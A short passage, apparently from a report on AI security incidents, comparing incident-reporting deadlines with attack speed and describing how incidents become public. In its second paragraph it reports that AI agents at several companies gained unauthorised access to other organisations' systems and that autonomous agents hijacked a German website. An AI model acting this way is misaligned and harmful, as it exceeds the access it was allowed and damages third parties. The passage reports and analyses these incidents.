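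These deadlines are long compared with the attacks. An attacker could complete seven ten-hour intrusions in a row in 72 hours, and 36 in 15 days. A report to the authorities rarely helps the first victim in time, but it can warn the next ones if the authorities pass it on. GTG-50020 attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. If it worked at an even pace, and the first company noticed at once but took the full 72 hours to report, the attacker would have reached about 22 companies by then.

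Where no deadline applies, an incident becomes public only if the company discloses it or someone else finds out. Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own runs in the days after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their agents had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In May, autonomous agents hijacked a German website, but the incident did not become public until months later, when Reuters linked it to OpenAI.
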